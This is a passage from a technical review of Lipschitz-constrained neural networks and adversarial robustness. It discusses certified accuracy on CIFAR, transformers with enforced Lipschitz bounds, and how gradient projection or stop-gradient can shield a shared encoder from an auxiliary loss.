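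Record results are harder to compare because they use different threat models. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of the time, which had about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at an l∞ size of 8/255. The l2 size of such an attack can be about twelve times the radius of 36/255 at which papers often report certified accuracy. Certified accuracy at 36/255 therefore covers much smaller attacks, although it comes with a proof.

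Chen and colleagues also tried to improve these networks by lowering a Lipschitz constant without retraining. They set small values inside an adversarially trained network to zero. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 70.69% to 71.70% on CIFAR-10 and from 42.67% to 44.00% on CIFAR-100, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 0.25 points.

This is poor evidence that the constant was responsible. Chen and colleagues reduce the size of a layer's output divided by the size of its input, while a Lipschitz constant concerns the change in output divided by the change in input. Their step also sets a value just below the threshold to zero and leaves one just above it unchanged. This makes the function discontinuous, so strictly speaking the modified network has no finite Lipschitz constant. Zeroing values also removes their gradients, which could mask the network from some attacks. Chen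 and colleagues tested for this with adaptive and transferred attacks and concluded that masking did not explain the gain.

### Transformers with enforced limits

Hard limits on the Lipschitz constant are more difficult to impose on attention. Ordinary dot-product attention has no finite global constant, so bounding it requires either limiting the size of the token vectors or using a different form of attention.

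*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) presents transformers whose Lipschitz bounds hold throughout training. With Muon as the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, networks performed as well as with the more common AdamW but had a lower Lipschitz bound. Each Muon update has a fixed spectral norm, so a single step can raise a layer's norm by at most that amount. A thousand steps of norm 0.001, for example, can add at most 1.

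A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% validation accuracy on Shakespeare's text. A larger one, with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10, reached 21% on internet text, while an unconstrained baseline reached 39.4%. To match the baseline, the bound had to rise to 10²⁶⁴. The network's actual Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, but a bound of that size cannot certify any useful robustness radius. These accuracies measure how well the models predict text, so they don't show whether the models resist attacks.

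### Shielding shared weights from an auxiliary loss

A limit on the shared encoder's Lipschitz constant applies whatever losses train the encoder. In the earlier example with two features, an auxiliary task led the encoder to multiply the fragile feature x₂ by 20. If the encoder's constant cannot exceed 1, the auxiliary head has to multiply by 20 instead, and the classifier does not use that head.

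Limiting the Lipschitz constant does not stop the auxiliary loss from shrinking the robust feature. Suppose the encoder's output becomes (0.1x₁, x₂), which still has a constant of 1. The inputs (1, 0.05) and (−1, −0.05) become (0.1, 0.05) and (−0.1, −0.05), and the max-margin head's score is proportional to 0.01x₁ + 0.05x₂. The certified radius is then 0.0125/0.051, or about 0.25, compared with about 1 if the encoder leaves both features unchanged. A square orthogonal layer would prevent this because it cannot shrink any direction. The constrained networks of Hu, Chiron, Khan and their colleagues had no auxiliary task, so their results do not show how robust a constrained encoder would remain in practice if trained with one.

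Gradient projection acts on the training steps. If the auxiliary gradient g_aux has a negative dot product with the main gradient g_main, the method removes the conflicting part:

new g_aux = g_aux − (g_aux·g_main / ‖g_main‖²) × g_main.

For example, if the main gradient is (1, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (−0.5, −2), projection changes the auxiliary gradient to (0, −2). To first order, the auxiliary step no longer increases the main loss. But if the second weight controls how far the encoder stretches a fragile feature, that weight still grows as fast as it would without projection.

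The two gradients may not conflict. In the two-feature example, stretching x₂ also increases the classifier's margin on ordinary inputs, so both gradients increase the stretching and projection has no effect. If an attack reverses the sign of x₂, more stretching lowers the correct class's score, and the gradients conflict. This example suggests that projection might protect robustness if the main gradient were computed on attacked images.

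Projection is meant to prevent negative transfer on ordinary inputs, and success at that is little evidence of robustness to attacks. Of the experiments described earlier, GAT provides the closest evidence on robustness: balancing the losses worked much better than weighting them equally. But GAT also penalises differences between the gradients and does not use this projection rule, so projection cannot explain its success.

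Stopping the auxiliary gradient at the encoder's output lets the auxiliary head learn from the shared features while only the main loss changes the encoder. With the same starting weights and batches, the encoder and classifier end up exactly as they would without the auxiliary task, with the same Lipschitz constants and robustness. This follows from the training rule, provided that nothing else connects the tasks. Auxiliary images could still alter normalisation statistics inside the encoder, for example, and clipping the combined gradient could change the main loss's steps.

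In a related setup, Khan and colleagues freeze the encoder before fitting the support vector and GLVQ heads, so neither head can make the encoder steeper. The heads still differ in robustness.

Stopping the gradient also removes any benefit the auxiliary task would have given the encoder, such as the gain from the vehicles-or-animals task in the GAT experiments.

Completely separate weights protect the classifier in the same way but require more parameters. Zhang and colleagues' mixed results for separate networks are averages over all the tasks, so they do not show how separation affected any single task.

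Splitting the branches early only partly protects the classifier. The auxiliary loss can still raise the norms of the few layers that the tasks share, and the rest of the classifier depends on the features those layers produce.
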